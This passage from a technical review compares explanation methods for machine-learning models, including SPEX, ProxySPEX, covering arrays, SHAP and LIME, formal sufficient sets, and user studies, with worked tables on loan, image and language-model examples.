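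The table shows how well each explanation predicted the output on 10,000 new random masks per text. An R² of 1 means the predictions were perfect, and 0 means they were no better than always predicting the average. "Other interactions" is the best result from the established interaction scores, which Kang and colleagues could compute only for short inputs.

| Input | SPEX | LIME | SHAP | Other interactions |
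|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | not feasible |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 | not feasible |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
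| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 | not feasible |

The comparison with SHAP is unfair, as Kang and colleagues partly acknowledge. Shapley values are designed to add up to the output for the complete text, not to predict the output when half the words are missing. LIME is a better comparison. SPEX did better than LIME in every group of texts, but its lead was as small as 0.05 for DROP paragraphs of 256 to 511 words. On short inputs, ordinary interaction scores did about as well as SPEX.

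For all but the shortest question-answering inputs, SPEX left between a third and about half of the variation unexplained. The test masks also hide about half of each text, so a high R² shows that the formula predicts the model's behaviour on heavily masked texts, but it is weaker evidence of how well the formula predicts the effects of small changes to the original.

Human annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question in HotpotQA, so explanations can also be checked against those sentences. SPEX's ten strongest interactions matched the marked sentences better than the ten strongest from two established interaction scores did. In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

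### ProxySPEX

Running a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of computation. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs by also using the fact that when a large group of words has a strong coefficient, its smaller subgroups usually do too. They checked this by dropping each word in turn from the strongest groups. In 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80 percent of the resulting smaller groups were also among the strongest.

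This partly follows from the Fourier transform. An output that requires five words to all be present has equally large coefficients for all 32 subsets of those words, even though no smaller group has any effect on its own. The finding is useful for designing an algorithm, but it does not show that the model builds its answer from the effects of single words.

ProxySPEX has four steps:

1. Mask random selections of the parts and run the model on each version.
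2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. These are decision trees added one after another, each of which corrects the errors of those before it.
3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the sentiment and captioning tasks.
4. If it improves the predictions, fit the sizes of these coefficients to the model's outputs again.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned photographs with 60 to 85 parts. The paper lists different Llama models for the question-answering tasks in its main text and its appendix. On the reviews and captions, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for the same accuracy, but it was only about three times as fast on the reviews and five times as fast on the captions. Across the four data sets,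 its predictions were roughly 15 to 25 percent more faithful than those of LASSO, a linear formula that scores only single parts.

These experiments used between 2 and 8 times n log<sub>2</sub> n runs, where n is the number of parts. That is about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 parts and 20,000 to 80,000 for 1,000. Butler and colleagues chose this rule as a rough guide, so longer texts may not need so many runs. Still, the tenfold saving may not carry over to texts much longer than the 512 words they tested.

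The trees also poorly predicted an artificial function that Butler and colleagues constructed from ten random groups of five parts, with no terms for smaller groups. A tree has no good way to choose its first split when masking any single part reveals nothing.

The parts can also be internal units of the model. In another experiment, Butler and colleagues treated 96 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as on/off factors. They measured the model's accuracy on history questions with each of 5,000 random selections of heads switched on, which took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. They then used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to keep. On new questions, the reduced model was more accurate than one reduced with LASSO or with the best of 5,000 random selections.

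ProxySHAP, the tree-based method described earlier, replaces the Fourier conversion with a faster calculation. Thies and colleagues say it can handle thousands of features. By their rule, though, correcting the trees' errors for triples among 1,000 words would take far more than a million runs.

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) suggests another way to save runs, by selecting a few important words first and computing interactions only among those. The study uses interactions to examine how further training changes language models, and argues that a small selection of words is often enough to estimate the overall distribution of interactions. Selecting words first is riskier for explaining one answer, because words that matter only jointly may not look important when scored separately.

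### Masks compared with covering arrays

The table compares the designs for a text of 1,000 words.

| Design | Runs | What the results can show |
|---|---|---|
| Covering array, strength 2 | 14 | whether any pair always changes the answer |
| Covering array, strength 3 | at most 80 | which pair changes the answer, if there is only one and no noise |
| SPEX, four switches | 2,688 | estimated sizes of the strongest interactions |
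| SPEX, eight switches | 43,008 | the same, for more interactions |
| ProxySPEX | about 20,000–80,000 | the same, if trees can imitate the model |

The figure of 80 comes from repeatedly doubling the number of words in an array. Each doubling gives every word a twin with the same column of values, then adds the rows of a pairwise array in which twins always have opposite values. Seven doublings turn 12 tests for eight words into 80 tests for 1,024 words.

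SPEX resembles a locating array in that both use masks chosen so that each suspected group produces a distinct pattern in the results. In a locating array, that pattern consists of passes and failures, and a single wrong result can point to the wrong combination. SPEX instead uses changes in a score, averages them over hundreds of runs and corrects some errors. It also finds many interactions at once. However, its random assignments only make success likely, while a locating array guarantees it if its assumptions hold.

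An analyst who wants one pair that flips the answer doesn't need 43,008 runs. It would be better to start with delta debugging or a small array, then run new tests on the pair it finds. SPEX is worth running when many groups contribute to the score and the analyst needs to know how much each one contributes.

### Varying the prompt

Testers can also vary the instructions given to a language model. *TCARD* (2026) treats this as a screening problem, where the aim is to find the few prompt components that improve accuracy, in as few runs as possible. A component might be a persona or a request to reason step by step. The paper cites evidence that reasoning step by step lowers accuracy on some tasks, and that one component can strengthen, weaken or cancel the effect of another.

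*TCARD* uses a statistical design that includes or omits each component and limits how many components a prompt can contain. The design is nearly balanced, which helps in estimating the components' effects, whereas a covering array may include some pairs of components much more often than others.

Pairwise testing takes more prompts when the number of components per prompt is limited. Six prompts can cover all pairs of eight components, but one of those prompts is empty and the others contain almost five components each on average. If a prompt can have no more than three, each component must appear in at least four prompts to be paired with the other seven. That is 32 appearances in total, which require at least 11 prompts. Each prompt also has to be tested on many questions to measure its accuracy. With 100 questions, the margin of error can be as much as 10 percentage points, so a tester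 could easily mistake chance variation for the effect of a harmful pair.

Kang and colleagues examined a prompt that makes models fail. In their version of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The prompt's last sentence adds that pulling it may cause physical strain because "you haven't yet stretched". GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1 percent of the time when asked whether it is true or false that you should not pull the lever.

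SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful four-way interaction among those two occurrences, "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that these words together recall the original puzzle, where pulling the lever saves five people, and that the model may have learned that version too closely. A tester could check this by renaming the trolley and the lever, separately and together, and comparing the error rates.

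A similar check used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which answered correctly only 11.8 percent of the time. SPEX gave many words in the last sentence negative scores, although the sentence supports the correct answer. Removing the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8 percent, so it contributed to the failures, but most of them had another cause.

### Predicting the effect of combined changes

*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) uses tests with one or two changes to the input to predict how accurate a model will be with three or four. Its tool, TestifAI, applies changes such as blur or typing errors at six levels of severity, where level 0 means no change. With three kinds of change, there are 6<sup>3</sup> = 216 possible combinations: one with no changes, 15 with one, 75 with two and 125 with all three.

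If the changes act independently, multiplying a model's accuracies under each change gives its expected accuracy under all of them. A model that keeps 90 percent accuracy under one change, 80 percent under another and 70 percent under a third should have an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 percent, under all three. A statistical test on the results for pairs can show whether the assumption of independence is reasonable. Because it often isn't, TestifAI trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on the 91 settings with at most two changes and uses it to predict the results for the other 125.

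| Task | Model | Accuracy without changes | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-5 | 98.4% | brightness, zoom, motion blur, shear |
| Small photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.7% | noise, brightness, compression, contrast |
| Objects in driving scenes | YOLOv11 | 82.2% | position, scale, contrast, brightness |
| Traffic signs | CNN-SE | 97.6% | darkness, transmission errors, blur, exposure |
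| Questions with the same meaning | RoBERTa | 91.2% | synonyms, typing errors, contractions, punctuation |

Arif and colleagues report an error of less than 7 percent when they average the predicted accuracy over groups of settings. The method needed 60 to 80 percent fewer runs than testing everything, partly because it stopped a test once its estimated accuracy had settled. For the same number of tests, training on the settings with the fewest changes gave better predictions than training on a random selection.

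The results are less impressive for the settings that TestifAI had not seen. More than 90 percent of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy, but this includes the 91 settings used for training. If all the larger errors were among the 125 new settings, up to 17 percent of those settings could have errors above 10 points. For the most severe settings, which all involved three changes, the averaged error reached 10.9 points. The three-change predictions were also not a completely independent test, because Arif and colleagues had used some three-change results to choose the forest's configuration.

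A random forest averages results from its training data, so it can never predict an accuracy lower than the lowest in that data, which covers only one or two changes. Accuracy tends to fall further with more changes, and a safety tester most needs to know about the worst cases. The multiplication rule can predict accuracies below that minimum.

The driving scenes and question pairs were easier to predict than the other tasks, despite having fewer examples. Arif and colleagues suggest this is because the models responded more consistently, and that some combinations may have had little or no effect. They warn that TestifAI can be wrong when three changes have a joint effect that doesn't appear in any pair, and recommend testing some triples if this seems likely.

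### Do trained models depend on small groups?

The fault studies of conventional software found no failure that needed more than six factors. If trained models were similar, analysts could safely limit their search to small combinations. Some of the best evidence on this comes from Kang and colleagues, who studied short inputs and fitted formulas containing every combination up to a given size. The R² of the best such formula is the share of the output's variation that those combinations account for.

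| Input | Single parts | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | not reported |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | not reported |

Single words and pairs explain nearly everything for short reviews, but only about two thirds for questions that require several facts. For those questions, even groups of up to four sentences leave 16 percent unexplained in the shortest inputs. Some of the remainder may be estimation error, but the task clearly makes a difference.

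Other evidence that the important groups are small is weaker than it first appears. Kang and colleagues say that these groups usually have fewer than five members, but they set SPEX's decoder to work reliably only for groups of up to five. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) concludes that a few small groups mainly determine a network's output, but it assumes that groups above a certain size have no effect. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that the strongest 3 to 5 percent of interactions closely reproduced language models' outputs on masked inputs. This shows that few interactions matter, but each of them could still involve many parts of the input.

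A formula limited to small groups can fit well even when the decision depends on a long combination. If a model gives an answer only when six sentences are all present, a formula limited to groups of four would still reach an R² of 0.89, because most of the 64 Fourier coefficients belong to groups of that size or smaller. In the earlier tiger photograph, single segments explained the score perfectly, but changing the label required masking 12 of them.

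The interaction rule counts the conditions needed to trigger a failure, so the most comparable evidence comes from experiments and proofs about decisions. One or two masked segments were often enough in the image study, but the guaranteed explanations for small neural networks typically involved far more than six features. An analyst therefore can't assume that the limit of six from software testing applies to a language model. It is safer to increase the group size step by step for each text and to check any combination found on new versions of that text.

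## What the comparisons show: accuracy, stability, cost and use by people

Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared their image explanations with SHAP's. Their method needed an average of 20 to 25 runs of VGG16 per photograph, while SHAP used 1,000. In all five photographs they show, SHAP gave positive scores to the segments that their method had masked. They conclude that combinatorial testing finds segments that matter to the model, using about a fortieth as many runs.

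### Twenty-five runs against 1,000

The combinatorial method uses its runs to find one altered version of each photograph that the model labels differently, but it found none for six of the 50 photographs. SHAP uses its runs to score every segment for each of the model's top three labels.

The figure of 1,000 was also a setting, which an analyst can lower if less accurate scores are acceptable. One way to estimate Shapley values is to add the segments in random orders. With 20 segments, 1,000 runs are enough for about 50 orders, and 25 runs are enough for only one. A single order gives the right scores only if the segments don't interact, so part of the saving is real. Measuring it would require lowering SHAP's setting until its scores became unreliable.

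The agreement between the tools is weak evidence because a positive score is easy to get. If 16 of 20 segments have positive scores, two segments picked at random will both be positive 63 percent of the time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues judged the agreement by looking at SHAP's coloured maps, and the five photographs are a selection from their results. A more informative test would be to mask segments in the order of their SHAP scores until the label changes, then compare the number of segments masked under each method.

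In one photograph, labelled "stage", the combinatorial method masked part of a performer's body but not the guitar or the microphone. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found this surprising, but SHAP also gave that segment a high score, which they took as confirmation. However, both tools run the model on masked pictures, so if the model reacted to the mask itself, both would point to the same wrong segment.

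They call this an initial comparison and planned a more comprehensive one. A good test would use models with a rule that the researchers built in, so that the right answer is known. The table shows three such rules for a photograph with 20 segments, along with Shapley values calculated for keeping the label.

| The model changes its label if | Shapley values | Smallest change that works |
|---|---|---|
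| segment 10 or segment 12 is masked | ½ each for 10 and 12 | either segment |
| segments 10 and 12 are both masked | ½ each for 10 and 12 | both segments |
| any 12 segments are masked | 1/20 for every segment | any 12 segments |

The ranking of the methods depends on what the test measures. SHAP correctly identifies which segments are involved for all three rules. When the task is to find the smallest change, a search for combinations can distinguish the first two rules, but SHAP cannot. For the third rule, a search for combinations may wrongly single out a pair that happened to occur in heavily masked pictures.

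### Attributions as advice

People often read an attribution as advice. If income has a score of +10, they expect a higher income to help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that such inferences can be no better than guessing.

Their theorem applies to attribution methods with two properties. The first is the efficiency axiom, which they call completeness and which requires the scores to add up to the output for the case minus the average output over a baseline. The second is that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the case.

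When a model has only one feature, completeness alone determines that feature's score. Suppose four models score loan applicants by income, the five incomes in the table are equally common, and the applicant earns 40,000.

| Model | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 | Average | Attribution at 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 40 | +10 |
| B | 30 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 40 | +10 |
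| C | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 40 | +10 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 60 | −10 |

Raising the applicant's income to 50,000 would help under model A, hurt under model B and make no difference under model C, yet income has the same attribution in all three. Models A and D are identical for incomes between 30,000 and 50,000, but the attributions for income have opposite signs.

The general theorem limits how well a user can tell from the attribution which of two ways a model behaves near the case, such as whether its output rises or falls with income. In the worst case, the chance of recognising a rising model and the chance of recognising a falling one add up to at most 100 percent, which a coin toss also achieves. The proof requires a baseline that includes values further from the case, and models flexible enough to bend there, as neural networks usually are. Linear models cannot bend,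 and the attributions give the right answer for them.

A worst-case proof doesn't show how often this problem occurs in trained models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight public data sets, five of tabular data and three of images. For 20 cases per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. They checked whether the attributions predicted the direction of the change in output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

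SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and two methods based on the model's slope at the case being explained sometimes did much better on tables. On images, every method performed close to guessing. The image tests used questions about single pixels, which few users would ask, so the results for tables matter more here.

SHAP's scores are still correct answers to a different question. Under models A, B and C, the applicant does score 10 points above the average. But people do draw the stronger conclusion. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the overall survival result.

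Their remedy is to run the model on the changes the user cares about. To find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature, they sample n values of it within a distance δ of the case and look for a change in output larger than ε. If the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, the chance of detecting a real sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))<sup>n</sup>

and the test never raises a false alarm. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a chance of 92 percent. The cost rises exponentially when several features have to change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a chance of over 90 percent.

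BEN and delta debugging also run the model on specific changes, so the theorem doesn't apply to those changes. But masking a feature completely doesn't show what a small increase in it would do.

Combinations found in recorded cases can also fail to distinguish models that treat unrecorded cases differently. Suppose the lender approves scores of at least 45 and the records contain only incomes of 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000. Models A and B both approve only the applicant with an income of 40,000, so any combination found in those records is the same for both models. But if that applicant's income rose to 50,000, A would still approve the application and B would reject it.

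### High scores for irrelevant features

In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), João Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang use formal explanation to criticise Shapley values. They call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. They give an example in which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value.

Their example has four abstract on/off features. In a concrete version, a bank might send a loan application to manual review if the applicant is a new customer and fails exactly one of three checks. One new customer passes all three checks, so the bank does not review that application. The Shapley values in the table treat a review as 1 and no review as 0, and average over all 16 possible applicants.

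| Feature | In a minimal sufficient set? | Shapley value | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New customer | no | +0.172 | 0 |
| Passed identity check | yes | −0.120 | 1/3 |
| Passed income check | yes | −0.120 | 1/3 |
| Passed address check | yes | −0.120 | 1/3 |

An applicant who passes all three checks avoids a review, whether new or not. Being new therefore did not affect this decision, but it has the largest score.

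Marques-Silva and Huang looked for such problems in all 65,534 non-constant functions of four on/off features. They counted a function as affected if the problem occurred in at least one of its 16 possible cases. The last column of the table gives the number of problems divided by the number of decisions. In the first three rows, this is an upper limit on the share of decisions with a problem, because one decision can have several.

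| Problem | Functions affected | Decisions affected |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a score other than zero | 99.7% | at most 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 62% | at most 10% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 12% | at most 4% |
| An irrelevant feature has the highest score of all | 2% | 0.16% |

The most striking failure is therefore rare among these functions, but a bank's model is unlikely to resemble a random function of four features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves further failures, including cases where an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score while a relevant one has zero.

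Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. This goes too far, because the new customer's score describes something true about the bank's rule. New customers face a review in three of the eight possible combinations of check results, and existing customers never do. Being new therefore counted against the applicant, who avoided a review by passing every check. Marques-Silva and Huang consider the argument that the score's sign conveys this, but reply that being new neither produced the decision nor could have changed it. The argument and the reply are both correct, but a reader who sees only a ranking of features will probably assume that the top one decided the case.

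The dispute is partly about the word "irrelevant". Marques-Silva and Huang apply it to features that don't matter for one decision, even if the model uses them for others. But *The Explanation Game* (2019) proves that a feature the model never uses always scores zero when absent features take their values from a reference case.

A feature can also be irrelevant because it adds nothing to a model's accuracy. If one thermometer reports Celsius and another Fahrenheit, either adds nothing to a model that already has the other. Shapley values based on accuracy divide the credit between them, because they average over situations in which only one is available. *Null importance* (2026) therefore warns against using these values as a general test of whether a feature adds anything. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) similarly criticizes a common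 accuracy-based definition under which a feature scores zero only if it is independent of the outcome and of every other feature.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the problem to the function that gives each set of features its value, and proposes replacing that function while keeping Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game — Rekindled* (2025) uses a replacement whose value depends on whether the set is sufficient for the decision. The last column of the bank table gives the scores when a sufficient set counts as 1 and any other set as 0. An irrelevant feature always scores zero, because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient.

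*Towards trustable SHAP scores* reports that the new functions used in the repair are at least as hard to compute as the old ones, though it also proposes simple changes to the SHAP software that fix some of the problems. The repaired scores still don't show how the features work together. For an applicant with both features, each feature scores ½ under AND, OR and XOR. This is an improvement for XOR, where ordinary Shapley values are both zero, but the applicant still can't tell from the scores whether losing one feature would change the decision.

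By definition, the criticism does not apply to minimal sufficient sets. It may apply to combinations found from records or a few tests, since an irrelevant value can occur in every failing test by chance. In the bank example, however, every reviewed applicant was new, so being new could not be part of a minimal combination that distinguishes the applicant who avoided review, even if some records are missing.

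### How a lender could hide its real rule

LIME and SHAP run the model on altered copies of a case, and these copies often contain combinations of values that no real applicant has. A dishonest lender could train a second program to recognise the copies and treat them differently from real applications.

Suppose the lender's program refuses everyone who lives in the south of the city. For inputs that look artificial, it switches to a decoy rule that refuses anyone with missed payments. An analyst uses SHAP to explain the refusal of a southern applicant with missed payments, with a northern applicant with a clean record as the baseline. SHAP combines the two applicants' features to create a southern applicant with a clean record and a northern applicant with missed payments. The lender's program classifies both as artificial.

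| Version | Decision under the real rule | Decision returned to SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| north, clean record | approve | approve |
| south, clean record | refuse | approve |
| north, missed payments | approve | refuse |
| south, missed payments | refuse | refuse |

SHAP gives missed payments a score of 1 and the address a score of 0, the opposite of the truth.

The trick works less well if the southern applicant has a good record, because the decoy would approve every altered copy while the lender refuses the original. Under SHAP's completeness property, the feature scores must add up to account for that refusal. If the applicant differs from the baseline in 20 features, each gets 1/20 of the total, so the address does not stand out from the other 19.

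Covering-array experiments have the same weakness, since they also use artificial inputs. In the first case, BEN would identify the missed payments as the cause. For the applicant with the good record, changing any feature would appear to lead to approval, which should make an analyst suspicious. Constraints that exclude unrealistic applicants make the tests harder for the lender to recognise.

Comparing recorded decisions avoids this trick. Everyone the lender refused lives in the south and nobody it approved does, so "lives in the south" is a distinguishing value. To hide it, the lender would have to falsify the records or choose which ones to hand over. The lender would find it much harder to deceive an auditor who chooses the records or submits realistic applications without saying they are tests.

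### What happens when the settings change

An analyst who reruns an explanation with slightly different settings wants the same answer. Attributions usually shift gradually as the settings change, while combinations tend to stay the same or change completely.

Exact Shapley values don't depend on the random seed, but estimates do. In the earlier example where the guarantor's Shapley value was 2/3, an estimate from 100 random orders will fall between about 0.57 and 0.76 in 95 percent of repetitions. A search through recorded cases has no random step, so it always returns the same combinations for the same table.

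BEN can flag different combinations as suspicious when the covering array changes. In the worked example from the image study, about 190 of the 760 pairs would look suspicious by chance. If the analyst shuffles which segment is assigned to which column and repeats the tests, only about 50 would be suspicious both times, and about 12 would remain after a third array. A real inducing pair stays suspicious every time, so the check is worth the extra 12 runs per array.

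Moving a cut between bins can remove a combination altogether. In the earlier example with pressure and volume, moving the pressure cut from 10 to 20 removed one under the strict rule. SHAP doesn't need bins because it can use the original numbers.

How an image is divided into segments affects both combinatorial testing and feature attribution. Suppose a model labels a bird as a stork only when both its beak and its legs are visible. The table shows the Shapley values when the segmentation algorithm leaves the beak whole and when it splits the beak in two.

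| Segmentation | Legs | Whole beak | Beak segments to mask to change the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak in one segment | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Beak in two segments, model needs both | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Beak in two segments, model needs either | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 |

The legs can appear half or twice as important as the beak, although neither the photograph nor the model has changed. For the combinatorial method, splitting a part raises the number of segments that must be masked together. If the beak were split into three segments and any one was enough for the model to reach its decision, a pairwise array would no longer guarantee a test that masks the whole beak.

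SHAP scores depend on the background data, the population that supplies the values for absent features. Suppose a lender approves only applicants with both a steady job and a clean record, and the two features are independent in each region. The table shows the scores for an approved applicant.

| Region | Have a steady job | Have a clean record | Score for job | Score for record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
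| North | 50% | 90% | 0.475 | 0.075 |
| South | 90% | 50% | 0.075 | 0.475 |

Feature attribution gives most of the credit to the rarer feature. The sufficient set is "steady job, clean record" in both regions because it depends only on the model and the applicant.

Combinations found in records can be less stable than SHAP scores when the analyst adds one case. Adding one case to a background set of 96 changes a SHAP score by at most about 0.02 if the output lies between 0 and 1. Adding one echidna to the 96 non-reptiles would eliminate at least two of the tortoise's six unique triples. A frequency threshold makes such losses less likely, since one exception changes a combination's frequency only slightly.

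An explanation should sometimes change abruptly, because two nearly identical applicants on either side of a decision boundary may need opposite advice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that attributions can fail as advice near such boundaries if they change smoothly from case to case. A combination can change at the boundary without being wrong, so stability alone is a poor measure of quality.

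### What people do with explanations

In the 2020 paper with the tortoise example, Kuhn and colleagues write that explainable AI will need extensive testing on people, which was outside the scope of their work. They base their case for combinations on psychological research and on the similarity of combinations to expert-system rules, which many people consider easy to understand.

Kuhn and colleagues cite research that found that people who ask "why?" usually have an alternative in mind. Someone who asks why a tortoise is a reptile may want to know why it isn't an insect, and "four legs" fully answers that question. Kuhn and colleagues contrast the tortoise with all the other classes at once, which takes three features. An analyst can bring the method closer to how people ask for explanations by finding out which alternative the person has in mind and putting only those animals in the non-class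 set.

Kampel and colleagues suggest a parallel between software testing and human cognition. They cite George Miller's 1956 paper on "the magical number seven, plus or minus two", about limits on how much information people can process. In NIST's studies, software faults never needed more than six factors. The similarity is intriguing but could easily be a coincidence. A limit on how much people can process would help explain why programmers write short conditions, but it isn't a reason to expect a neural network to depend on small combinations, because training doesn't require anyone to understand the result.

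An experiment could test part of this idea by giving people explanations with two to eight conditions and asking them to predict the model's decisions on new cases. If Kampel and colleagues are right, accuracy should fall once explanations have more conditions than people can handle. A control group without explanations would show how accurately people can predict from the cases alone.

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 articles on explanations and their users, covering systems such as search engines and recommenders. It distinguishes measures of an explanation's own quality from measures of its effects on people. Earlier reviews it summarises found that questionnaires mostly cover transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust, while other measures cover how well people understand a system or perform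 a task with it.

Task performance is a better measure than trust or satisfaction for comparing attributions with combinations. Trust is a poor measure because an accurate explanation of a bad model should reduce it. For example, when LIME showed that a newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", readers had good reason to trust the classifier less, despite its 94 percent accuracy. Satisfaction is also unreliable, because people favour simple explanations.

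The choice of task in a user study can determine which kind of explanation does better. Readers who see every sufficient combination are better able to judge whether an applicant would be refused the loan after losing a steady job, while attributions are more useful for judging how far the applicant's score would fall. A fair study would include both questions. If each person answered only one, the study would need about 93 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 50 to 70 percent.

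Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which people's knowledge of AI affected how they perceived its explanations, so results from engineers may not apply to loan applicants. They also cite a review that found that asking for clarification and simulating changes to the input were especially common ways of interacting with explanations. Simulation suits the contrastive approach because applicants can try the changes they are considering.

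### Matching the method to the question

Users ask different kinds of question, including why, why not, what if and how to. The table matches the main kinds to methods and shows how much computation each one needs, using figures from the studies and worked examples where possible.

| Question | Method | Approximate cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets these cases apart from the others? | Distinguishing combinations | no new runs, but often hundreds of records | the combination is unique by chance, or the model uses something else |
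| Which features were enough for this decision? | Anchors, or a formal proof | 59 runs without an exception to limit exceptions to 5%; seconds to hours for a proof | rare exceptions, or a proven set too large to read |
| What would change this decision? | Covering array with BEN, or delta debugging | 16 to 25 runs in the examples | unrealistic inputs, and other answers left unfound |
| Would a small change in one feature matter? | Rerun the model with several values | 5 runs or more | in real life, other features change too |
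| How much did each feature contribute? | SHAP | 1,000 runs in the image study | the scores depend on the baseline and are easily mistaken for advice |
| Which features matter overall? | Average size of SHAP scores over many cases | 100,000 runs for 100 cases at 1,000 each | the average hides differences between subgroups |
| Which features act jointly? | Interaction scores | about 1,000 runs for small inputs, 2,688 to 43,008 for 1,000 words with SPEX | the result depends on the index, and large groups may be missed |
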